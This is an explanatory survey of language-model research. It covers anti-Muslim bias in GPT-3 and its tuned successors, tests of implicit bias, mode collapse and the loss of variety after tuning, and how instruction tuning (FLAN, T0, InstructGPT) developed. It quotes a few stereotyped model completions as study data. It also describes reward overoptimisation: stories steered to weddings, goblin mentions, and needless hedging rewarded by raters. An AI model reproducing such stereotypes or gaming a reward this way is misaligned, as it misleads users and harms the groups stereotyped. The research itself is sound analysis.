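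In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the test on InstructGPT and read the violent completions. In 27% of them, the people named in the prompt were not the perpetrators. In another check, 16% left it unclear whether the act was a crime.

If the same shares applied to GPT-3, its 66 violent completions for Muslims would fall to about 48 without the first kind of error and 38 without either, assuming that no completion had both. The figure for Christians would fall by the same proportion, from about 15 to 9, because these errors did not depend on religion. The figure for Muslims would therefore still be more than four times as high.

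InstructGPT rarely wrote violent completions when the prompt only named a religion. Hemmatian and Varshney then replaced the religion with made-up names typical of its followers and, in further tests, with the names of celebrities known for something other than violence. The table counts only completions in which the named person was a criminal perpetrator. The percentages assume an equal number of prompts for each religion.

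| Prompt | Muslim | Christian | Hindu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the religion | 5 (2.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Uses common names | 18 (11.3%) | 8 (5.0%) | 4 (2.5%) |
| Uses celebrities' names | 9 (5.6%) | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (2.5%) |

Hemmatian and Varshney suggest that the tuning weakened the link between religious labels and violence, but that names bypassed the tuning. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because common names also led to more violent text about Christians and Hindus.

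A full name followed by "walked into a" also reads like the first line of a crime report. In one completion, a man walked into a police station in Lahore and confessed to a murder. Armed robbery and domestic violence appeared for all three religions, but bombs and terrorism appeared only for Muslims. The names seem to have made InstructGPT more likely to write crime news in general, and the religion they suggested to have influenced which crime it wrote about.

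Knowledge about a person sometimes prevented the stereotype. Given the name of a television journalist, InstructGPT wrote that he introduced himself to a newspaper's receptionist. But it wrote that another real journalist had carried a bomb into a hospital.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, ran a larger version of the test and added ChatGPT. When the prompt named the religion, ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's, though weaker than GPT-3's. Their stricter definition of violence explains part of the difference from GPT-3. When the prompt used common names, ChatGPT and InstructGPT wrote violent completions about equally often.

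Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that further development undid much of the earlier debiasing. Their results show that a newer model can be more biased on the same prompt, but the cause is uncertain. ChatGPT was tuned on dialogues, so it may treat an unfinished sentence differently.

A model's associations in stories don't necessarily carry over to its decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo approved loan applicants described as Muslim slightly more often than those described as Jewish or Buddhist.

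### From co-occurrence to completions

Models learn associations largely from which words appear near each other in the training text. A newspaper that mentions Muslims mostly in reports about attacks can create a link between Muslims and violence without calling Muslims violent. Some training text is openly hostile. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of extremist speech in training data, quotes a text with a running total of "Islamic terror attacks".

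Each time "bomb" follows a mention of Muslims in the training text, training raises the probability of "bomb" in similar contexts. When the model writes, a small difference in the probability of one early word can decide the topic of the whole passage. For example, the association might make GPT-3 slightly more likely to continue "Two Muslims walked into a church" with "carrying" than with "and sat down". Once it has written "carrying", it is likely to name a weapon, and after that to describe an attack.

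Co-occurrence can produce a stereotype by itself. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, cite several studies of much simpler programs that represent a word's meaning only by the words found near it. Trained on ordinary text, these programs show associations similar to those people show in psychological tests. This evidence doesn't establish how strong a stereotype will be in GPT-3's completions.

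Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, looked for the association inside five models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into features that ideally each represent one concept. They then counted the features that sentences such as "This is the Quran" shared with sentences about terrorism. In GPT-2 small, Islam shared 42 features with terrorism, and the other four religions shared 35 to 38. Islam had the highest count in all five models, but the difference was small in Llama 3.1, where Islam shared 12 features and the others shared 10 or 11.

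In another test, they searched for words about crime in the texts that most strongly activated each religion's features. Islam ranked highest in three models, but Hinduism did in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1. The differences between religions were much smaller than the gap between 66% and 15% in GPT-3's completions, so shared features are at most part of the explanation.

### Copying a skew or amplifying it

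To tell whether a model copies a skew or amplifies it, researchers have to compare its outputs with its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) introduced a way to do this for models that label images. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) uses a simple version:

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Here *T* is the percentage of women among the training images for an occupation, and *G* is the percentage among the generated images. Suppose 30% of the engineers in the training images are women. If 30% of the generated engineers are women too, *A* is 0 and the model has copied the skew. If only 20% are, *A* is 10 and the model has amplified it. If 40% are, *A* is −10 and the model has reduced it.

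Whether a model copied or amplified an association also depends on which training passages one counts. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 passages about Muslims, of which 1,000 are violent. Only 50 of the 10,000 begin with two Muslims walking into a place, and 33 of those are violent. If a model given that opening as a prompt writes violent completions 66% of the time, it seems to amplify the 10% rate across all the passages more than sixfold, but it exactly matches the rate among the 50 that begin like the prompt. Abid and colleagues measured only GPT-3's outputs, so their results can't show whether it copied or amplified.

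Decoding can amplify a skew even if the model's probabilities match the training text. Suppose a model makes a single choice between using a theme and not using it, and the theme has a probability of 60%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to 69%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%. A theme with a probability of 30% would instead fall to 16% at the lower temperature and to zero under greedy decoding.

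*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes the model's biases as representative of its training text. Other models can amplify the biases in their text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the open model OLMo 7B with a sample of its training text. The sample already under-represented women in various occupations, and the base model made the imbalance worse. Two instruction-tuned versions mentioned women much more often, so tuning can reduce a skew that a base model amplified.

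*FinGPT* (2023) asked a Finnish model with 13 billion parameters to name people in different occupations. The shares of male and female names broadly matched Finland's labour statistics. This suggests the model was closer to copying the gender balance it learned from, but the training text may have had a different balance from actual jobs.

### Labels and indirect cues in 2025 and 2026

Many recent models avoid stereotypes when a prompt names a group but not when it only hints at one. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about two people. The text didn't give enough information to answer, so the right answer was "unknown". One version named the groups, for example a Muslim and a Christian, and the other gave indirect cues, such as "Person A prays namaz" (the daily Muslim prayer).

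Their bias score combines how often a model picks a person with how often its picks fit a stereotype:

$$\text{bias} = (\text{share not answering "unknown"}) \times (2 \times \text{share of picks that fit the stereotype} - 1)$$

A score of 1 would mean that the model always picked the person who fits the stereotype.

| Model | "Unknown", explicit | "Unknown", indirect | Bias, explicit | Bias, indirect |
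|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

When the extra sentences contained only neutral details, such as a blue pen, the open models answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the added text alone did not cause the drop.

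But a model that answers when the text gives no answer isn't always stereotyping. GPT-5-mini picked a person 58% of the time after indirect cues, and about 58% of those picks fitted the stereotype, not far from the 50% expected without bias. About 71% of the open models' picks fitted it. Their average bias score was 0.11 for religion and 0.60 for caste.

Telling the open models to be fair cut their average bias from 0.31 to 0.13, and adding five solved examples to the prompt cut it to 0.06. The examples also raised the share of correct "unknown" answers to 89%, so they may have mainly taught the models when to decline to answer. Bias about religion fell to 0.02, but bias about caste was still 0.23.

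Apsel and Jones used a more indirect test. They gave models a shuffled list of words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" and told them to write one of two words, such as "church" or "mosque", after each. A score of 1 means a model always paired the Christian word with good words and the Muslim word with bad ones, and 0 means no preference.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
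| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.825 | −0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.513 | −0.011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.020 | 0.200 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.037 | 0.057 |

The Claude result is better evidence that reasoning helps than the comparison between GPT-4.1 and o3, because those two are different models. The changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant.

Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups. For example, "cause" tends to appear near bad things and "restore" near good ones, and models kept making these pairings. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values the models learned in later training. If so, reasoning lets a model avoid expressing a stereotype but doesn't erase the co-occurrence behind it.

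In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) hid people's race, religion and gender in logic puzzles. Across 13 models, the models decided against the person described in a dilemma 4.4 percentage points more often than when the prompt stated the person's group. Decisions about Muslims became less favourable in 10 models, although the average change was among the smallest for any group. Decisions about White people and men also became less favourable, so the results may partly reflect the effort of solving a puzzle. GPT-4o and two other models made more favourable decisions overall when the group was hidden.

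In other tests, labels did not make models fairer. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) studied how models match words with names. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to pair Straattaal, a Dutch urban youth language, with names linked to a migration background. Naming the language and the ethnic groups strengthened this pattern. The labels may have turned the task into a question about who speaks Straattaal, which a model could answer from knowledge.

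*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no reliable differences by race or sex in how models rated patients' pain or recommended strong opioids. This held whether the prompt stated the patient's race and sex or only gave a name. The study used 30 to 60 pairs of cases for each group, so it could have missed small differences.

One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't infer a user's group from indirect cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99.3% of the time when they said they were, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names. If a model treats people with different names alike, it may be unbiased, or it may not have connected the names with any group.

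## Why did tuned models keep returning to the same topics?

Tuned models also gave the same few answers on harmless subjects that involved no stereotypes. Early in 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times for their paper *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023). They used ten different wordings and started a new conversation for each request, so earlier jokes couldn't influence later ones. Of the 1,008 jokes they received, 917 were versions of the same 25.

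The most common joke, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow that won an award for being "outstanding in his field". Together with three others, about a blushing tomato, a sad maths book and untrustworthy atoms, it made up half of the total.

All 25 jokes were already on the web. About half of the remaining jokes were altered versions of stock ones, and some no longer made sense. In one, a man puts his money in a blender because he wants "to make time fly", a punchline from a joke about a watch. ChatGPT rarely wrote anything new in response to an open request, but it did when Jentzsch and Kersting named an unusual subject, such as machine learning, though most of those jokes were weak.

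### Stock answers from text-davinci-002

Users had noticed the same narrowness before ChatGPT came out. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, compared text-davinci-002 with the base model davinci. The mode is the most common value in a distribution, and mode collapse means that nearly all of a model's outputs are one or a few common ones. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, while davinci's replies varied widely. Text-davinci-002 often gave a single next token a probability above 99%.

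The two models also differed when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97 with one prompt and usually favoured 97, 33 or 42 with others. Its top choice had a probability of about 10% to 70%.

Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense, because the unlikely tokens include far more nonsense than sensible alternatives.

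Janus also edited an answer halfway through and let the model continue from there. After most edits, the text soon returned to the same conclusion, that everyone must decide for themselves whether bugs are real.

Janus originally attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback, both in the post and in its title. Janus later added a correction at the top because text-davinci-002 had not been trained that way. The observations are still valid, but they can't show that reinforcement learning causes mode collapse.

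A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which did go through reinforcement learning, and found no preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model was not consistently more varied than the tuned ones. One commenter objected that this kind of test can miss the problem, because a model may have many choices at each token and still end every story in the same place. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote only greeting-card poetry, while text-davinci-002 could vary its subjects and verse forms.

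### Base and tuned models on the same prompts

Later experiments used open models, so researchers knew which base model each tuned one came from. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base model's answers were much closer to evenly spread. All the tuned versions favoured 7, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time.

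They also ran small poetry contests on four everyday topics, in which people compared poems from the base model and two tuned ones. In all four contests, the base model wrote the poem judged most original and a tuned model wrote the one judged most pleasant.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much stories from the open model Olmo 3 varied in meaning. They drew 16 stories per prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. The base model scored 6.9 and the two main tuned versions about 2.6. The wording of the stories became more varied even as their content became more alike, which supports the commenter's objection to looking only at tokens.

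A model acting as judge preferred the tuned stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of a base model's variety comes from bad writing, so less variety is not always worse.

### How a preference for familiar text narrows a model

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, models learn to maximise a reward that gives extra credit for familiar text.

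Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of giving the answer *y* to a certain prompt. This is a reasonable measure of how familiar the answer is, since the base model learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. The reward is then

$$r(y) = u(y) + a \log \pi_0(y)$$

where $u(y)$ is how good the answer really is and *a* is the strength of the raters' preference for the familiar.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $\pi(y)$ is the tuned model's probability and *b* is the strength of the penalty, training maximises

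$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \; - \; b \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can make one answer more likely only by making others less likely. At the maximum, no such transfer brings any gain, which means that the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is the same for every answer:

$$r(y) - b \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - b = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

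$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}$$

Putting in the reward from above turns the familiarity bonus into an extra power of $\pi_0$:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + a/b}\; e^{u(y)/b}$$

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base probability raised to a power greater than 1.

Suppose a base model picks one of two equally good story topics 60% of the time and the other 40%. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives 77% and 23%. With a power of 10, the split would be 98% to 2%. A weak preference can therefore have a large effect if the penalty is also weak.

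The formula may also explain why ChatGPT told old jokes. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, and a well-known joke is much more likely than any particular new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model tells one of 25 stock jokes half the time (2% each) and one of 1,000 new jokes the other half (0.05% each). Even a power of 2 raises the stock jokes' share from 50% to 98%.

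### Testing this explanation

Zhang and colleagues looked for the preference in a public collection of rated answers. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful. The estimate of *a* was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of familiarity and 0.65 with another.

This is good evidence that the preference exists, but it doesn't establish the power in the formula. Zhang and colleagues averaged the log probability over the tokens of each answer, whereas the formula uses the total, which is many times larger for a long text. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so raters may have rewarded clear writing that happened to be more probable.

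The poetry contests provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Raters' overall preference for a poem had a correlation of 0.34 with how pleasant they found it and −0.08 with how original they found it.

Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so under this explanation a tuned model's most common answer should also be the base model's. This is true of Llama 3.1, whose base version already chose 7 slightly more often than other numbers. But text-davinci-002's preference for 97 did not come from davinci. It did not seem to come from code-davinci-002, the more likely base model, either, so something other than a preference for the familiar must have made 97 the most common answer of text-davinci-002.

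The timing is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage in the training of Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on demonstrations, then to 10.8% after training on preferences between answers. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model learned from any preferences. A bias in ratings can explain that part only if the demonstrations came from models that ratings had already made less varied.

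### Narrow demonstrations

A model that learns from demonstrations copies their range as well as their quality. If nearly all the example stories come from one or two sources, the model learns the habits of those sources.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this with three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Think learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations written by only two other models. Instruct then learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or preferences. The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

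| Version | Demonstrations | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The narrow demonstrations reduced variety the most. Instruct started from the Think model after its demonstration stage, and Instruct's wider range of examples restored some of the variety that Think had lost. Preference training then removed most of what they had restored, and the two versions ended up about equally narrow. Evidently, both demonstrations and preferences can narrow a model.

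The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety. RL-Zero's stories stayed as varied as the base model's, though they were no better. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of human ratings, because the training didn't reward good creative writing.

The chat format may add to the narrowing. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that the markers separating a user's turn from the model's make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures. Janus had earlier found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even random numbers when the prompt looked like a Python session, but much less even ones when the same code appeared inside a chat.

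### Weddings, safe answers and goblins

A reward can also favour a particular subject directly. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told Janus about a model that researchers there had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. The model ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it was continuing. Usually the plot led there fairly naturally, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The account is second-hand, and the researchers had tried only prompts from fiction.

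The earlier formula explains this without assuming any preference for the familiar. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a base model's stories ends with a wedding, and that ending earns one more point of reward than any other. With a penalty strength *b* of 1, the reward multiplies the odds of a wedding by *e*, or about 2.7, so weddings remain rare. With *b* at 0.1, it multiplies them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and 96% of the stories end with a wedding.

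Rewards for safe answers could work in the same way. Saying there is no one answer is unlikely to offend anybody, and Janus at first suspected that text-davinci-002 had learned to say it from examples about controversial questions. Janus later doubted this because the model was just as repetitive in a comic story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, in which the narrator kept walking out. But when *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tested davinci on the story at a low temperature, the narrator left in six of ten continuations. The story is therefore weak evidence against Janus's first explanation, which nobody has confirmed either.

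A case from 2025 and 2026 has a much better-documented cause. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's responses 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward scored outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same task. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

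The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI had reused some of the model's outputs as demonstrations, so each round of training could pass the habit on to the next. GPT-5.5 never had the setting, but it still mentioned goblins often because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Goblins are unusual in metaphors, so a preference for familiar text can't explain the habit.

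### Do different models give the same answers?

Models that learn from similar text and go through similar tuning may also become more alike. In the earlier example, two base models that each choose between the topics 60% to 40% pick the same one 52% of the time. Raising those probabilities to the power of 3 and rescaling them increases the agreement to 65%.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, chose 100 and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They compared the answers by turning each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1, and answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

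For the 25 models that Jiang and colleagues describe in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The researchers mention shared training data and training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but did not test either.

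*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Any two answers to the same request share a subject, a length and a style, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. Answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

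Schaeffer and colleagues agree that models usually compare time to a river. The river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers they re-examined and 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects they tried. People have also compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit. Nobody has collected human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried on a small scale, but suspected that most of the answers they received came from language models.

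### Asking for several answers

A different prompt can recover much of the missing variety. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, three stories that had to open with "Without a goodbye" all began with a woman called Elara vanishing from her side of the bed. The researchers then asked for five responses at once, each with its probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. The new stories were about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses during a song.

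The method is based on the idea that a narrowed model still gives the most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. For the Tulu model after preference training, it raised the variety of poems from about 11% to 30%, two thirds of the base model's level.

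Asking for probabilities may not make much difference. People rated how much the jokes in a pair differed, on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83. Asking for five at once raised this to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised it only to 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 under the same three conditions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers to a question. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did about equally well either way.

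Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a model can't solve the problem alone, because the narrowing is in the model's parameters. They tested only one such change, stopping the model from reasoning before it answered, and it restored almost no variety. Rewording the request does more, but its effect is uncertain. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to work out which metaphor most models would choose and then pick another, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers were too unclear to classify.

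## How did models learn to follow instructions?

The tuning that left models with fewer jokes and stories also got them to answer requests instead of continuing them. In 2021, Google researchers and a large open collaboration tuned base models on existing datasets that they had rewritten as instructions. OpenAI instead paid people to write and rank responses.

### Instructions made from old datasets

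Researchers had already published many datasets for single language tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues rewrote 62 of them as instructions. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, such as "Please translate this sentence to French:" followed by a gap for the sentence. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a label. They then trained a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on these instructions and called the result FLAN.

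The FLAN researchers tested whether the model could follow instructions for kinds of task it hadn't been tuned on. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task, left one group out of the tuning and tested the model on that group. A model tested on translation had therefore been tuned without any translation instructions, though its original training text contained several languages.

Without any worked examples, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples. These counts use the template that did best on separate data, so they slightly overstate FLAN's performance. Tuning didn't help much with sentence-completion tasks, where FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven datasets. A base model already finishes sentences, so an instruction to do so adds little.

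The open collaboration built a similar model called T0, which Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Volunteers contributed 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and T0 learned from 39 of the datasets. It was then tested on 11 datasets for types of task it had not been tuned on, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of them with about a sixteenth as many parameters. The two models differ in architecture and original training, so tuning may not explain the whole result, but T0 clearly beat its base model, T5, on all 11.

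The organisers removed prompts that required counting or picking out an item by its number. If a prompt required the position of an answer in a passage, they replaced it with one that required the answer's words. T0's training therefore included no tasks like naming the fourth word of a sentence.

### More tasks, more wordings and larger models

Both teams varied one part of their method at a time to see what mattered. Wei and colleagues tuned models on one to seven groups of tasks and tested them on three others. The average score rose with every added group except sentiment tasks such as film reviews, and it was still rising at seven groups. Sanh and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, and the typical score improved on all five test datasets both times.

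The two teams got different results when they trained on more wordings of each task. Sanh and colleagues found that training T0 with one prompt per dataset already improved substantially on the base model. Using an average of 5.7 prompts raised the median score on 8 of 11 datasets and narrowed the gap between good and bad wordings on 7. Wei and colleagues found that extra templates made almost no difference to FLAN. Sanh and colleagues suggest that this may be because their prompts were more varied. One prompt, for instance, was written from the point of view of a website administrator who wants to merge duplicate questions.

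The wording of a prompt affected how well the untuned GPT-3 performed. Sanh and colleagues gave it ten prompts for RTE, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 58.8% with one prompt, but its median score with the other nine was 53%, close to guessing.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. On unseen tasks, tuning improved FLAN models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the practice tasks used up the small models' capacity. However, Sanh and colleagues found that tuning helped a model with only 3 billion parameters, so the threshold in the FLAN experiment isn't a general rule. Their models had a different architecture and had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text.

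Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions were necessary. They trained one model on inputs and outputs alone, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and another with only the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on unseen tasks, which suggests that FLAN had learned from the instructions as well as from the examples.

### InstructGPT's three stages

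The old datasets didn't test most of what OpenAI's customers wanted from a model. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tuned GPT-3 mainly on prompts that customers had submitted, with the help of about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to predict them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
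2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from the models. A separate model with 6 billion parameters, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
3. The tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model gives each response a score *r*. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a contractor will prefer response A to response B:

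$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores 2 points more than response B, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers A is 88%. Training raises the predicted probability of the preferences that contractors expressed. Ranking nine responses to a single prompt gives 36 pairwise comparisons to train on.

In the third stage, a penalty kept the model close to the version from the first stage. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at translation and some reading tests, so Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, which reversed most of the decline.

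All this took little computation compared with the original training of GPT-3, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (each is a million billion operations per second for a day). The demonstration stage took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%.

### A small model preferred to a large one

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. To give GPT-3 a better chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would make it follow instructions, and the team used the best one they found. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT's responses 71% of the time.

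The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3 was given the opening text. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but InstructGPT also did better on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

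The variety of the tuning data seems to have mattered more than its quantity. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

However, a preferred response isn't necessarily precise. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gave OpenAI's models feedback on a sentence containing offensive words, which the models had to remove.

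| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Larger models did much better on this task, while tuning made almost no difference. The largest untuned model scored about fifteen times as high as the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. A small tuned model can evidently write more helpful replies to typical requests than a large untuned one and still be much worse at exact edits.

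### New languages and simple mistakes

InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions that its tuning had barely covered. More than 96% of the tuning data was in English, but when Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with three more requests for stories. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the point, and they note that InstructGPT often answered other foreign-language prompts in English.

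InstructGPT made some simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it discussed several theories without rejecting the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately. Contractors had been told to reward humility, so the reward model may have learned to give hedged answers higher scores.

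InstructGPT also did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and it struggled to write a summary in a given number of sentences. These failures resemble GPT-2's in the Turking Test, where it almost never picked out the word it was asked for from a sentence.

### Do tuned models read the instructions?

A model can do the right task without using the instruction that describes it. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* with more than 30 templates for RTE. Some templates gave a proper instruction. Others described a different task, contained an irrelevant remark or joined the two sentences with nothing in between.

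T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, scored 78% both when the prompt was "Are we justified in saying" followed by the second sentence and when it was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that obeyed the grammar prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. When a complaint about Middle English grammar replaced the instruction, T0++ scored 72%.

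Webson and colleagues later found that people also ignore an irrelevant remark but follow a clear request for another task. The 78% on the grammar question is therefore a sign of failure, while the 72% is not.

Webson and Pavlick also trained models on 4 to 256 labelled examples and gave GPT-3 examples in its prompt. The models learned about as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. This is weaker evidence that models ignore instructions, because an instruction adds little when the examples already define the task.

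The words that models had to answer with mattered more than the instructions. After 32 examples, a small model, ALBERT, did 22.2 percentage points better when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant that. Models also learned much more slowly when they had to answer "cat" or "dog" than when they could answer "yes" or "no". "Yes" and "no" fit this kind of question in ordinary English, so a model that has learned ordinary English starts with an advantage.

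Broader tuning seemed to make instructions matter more. When models were given no examples, only T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind of template.

### Training with the instructions stripped out

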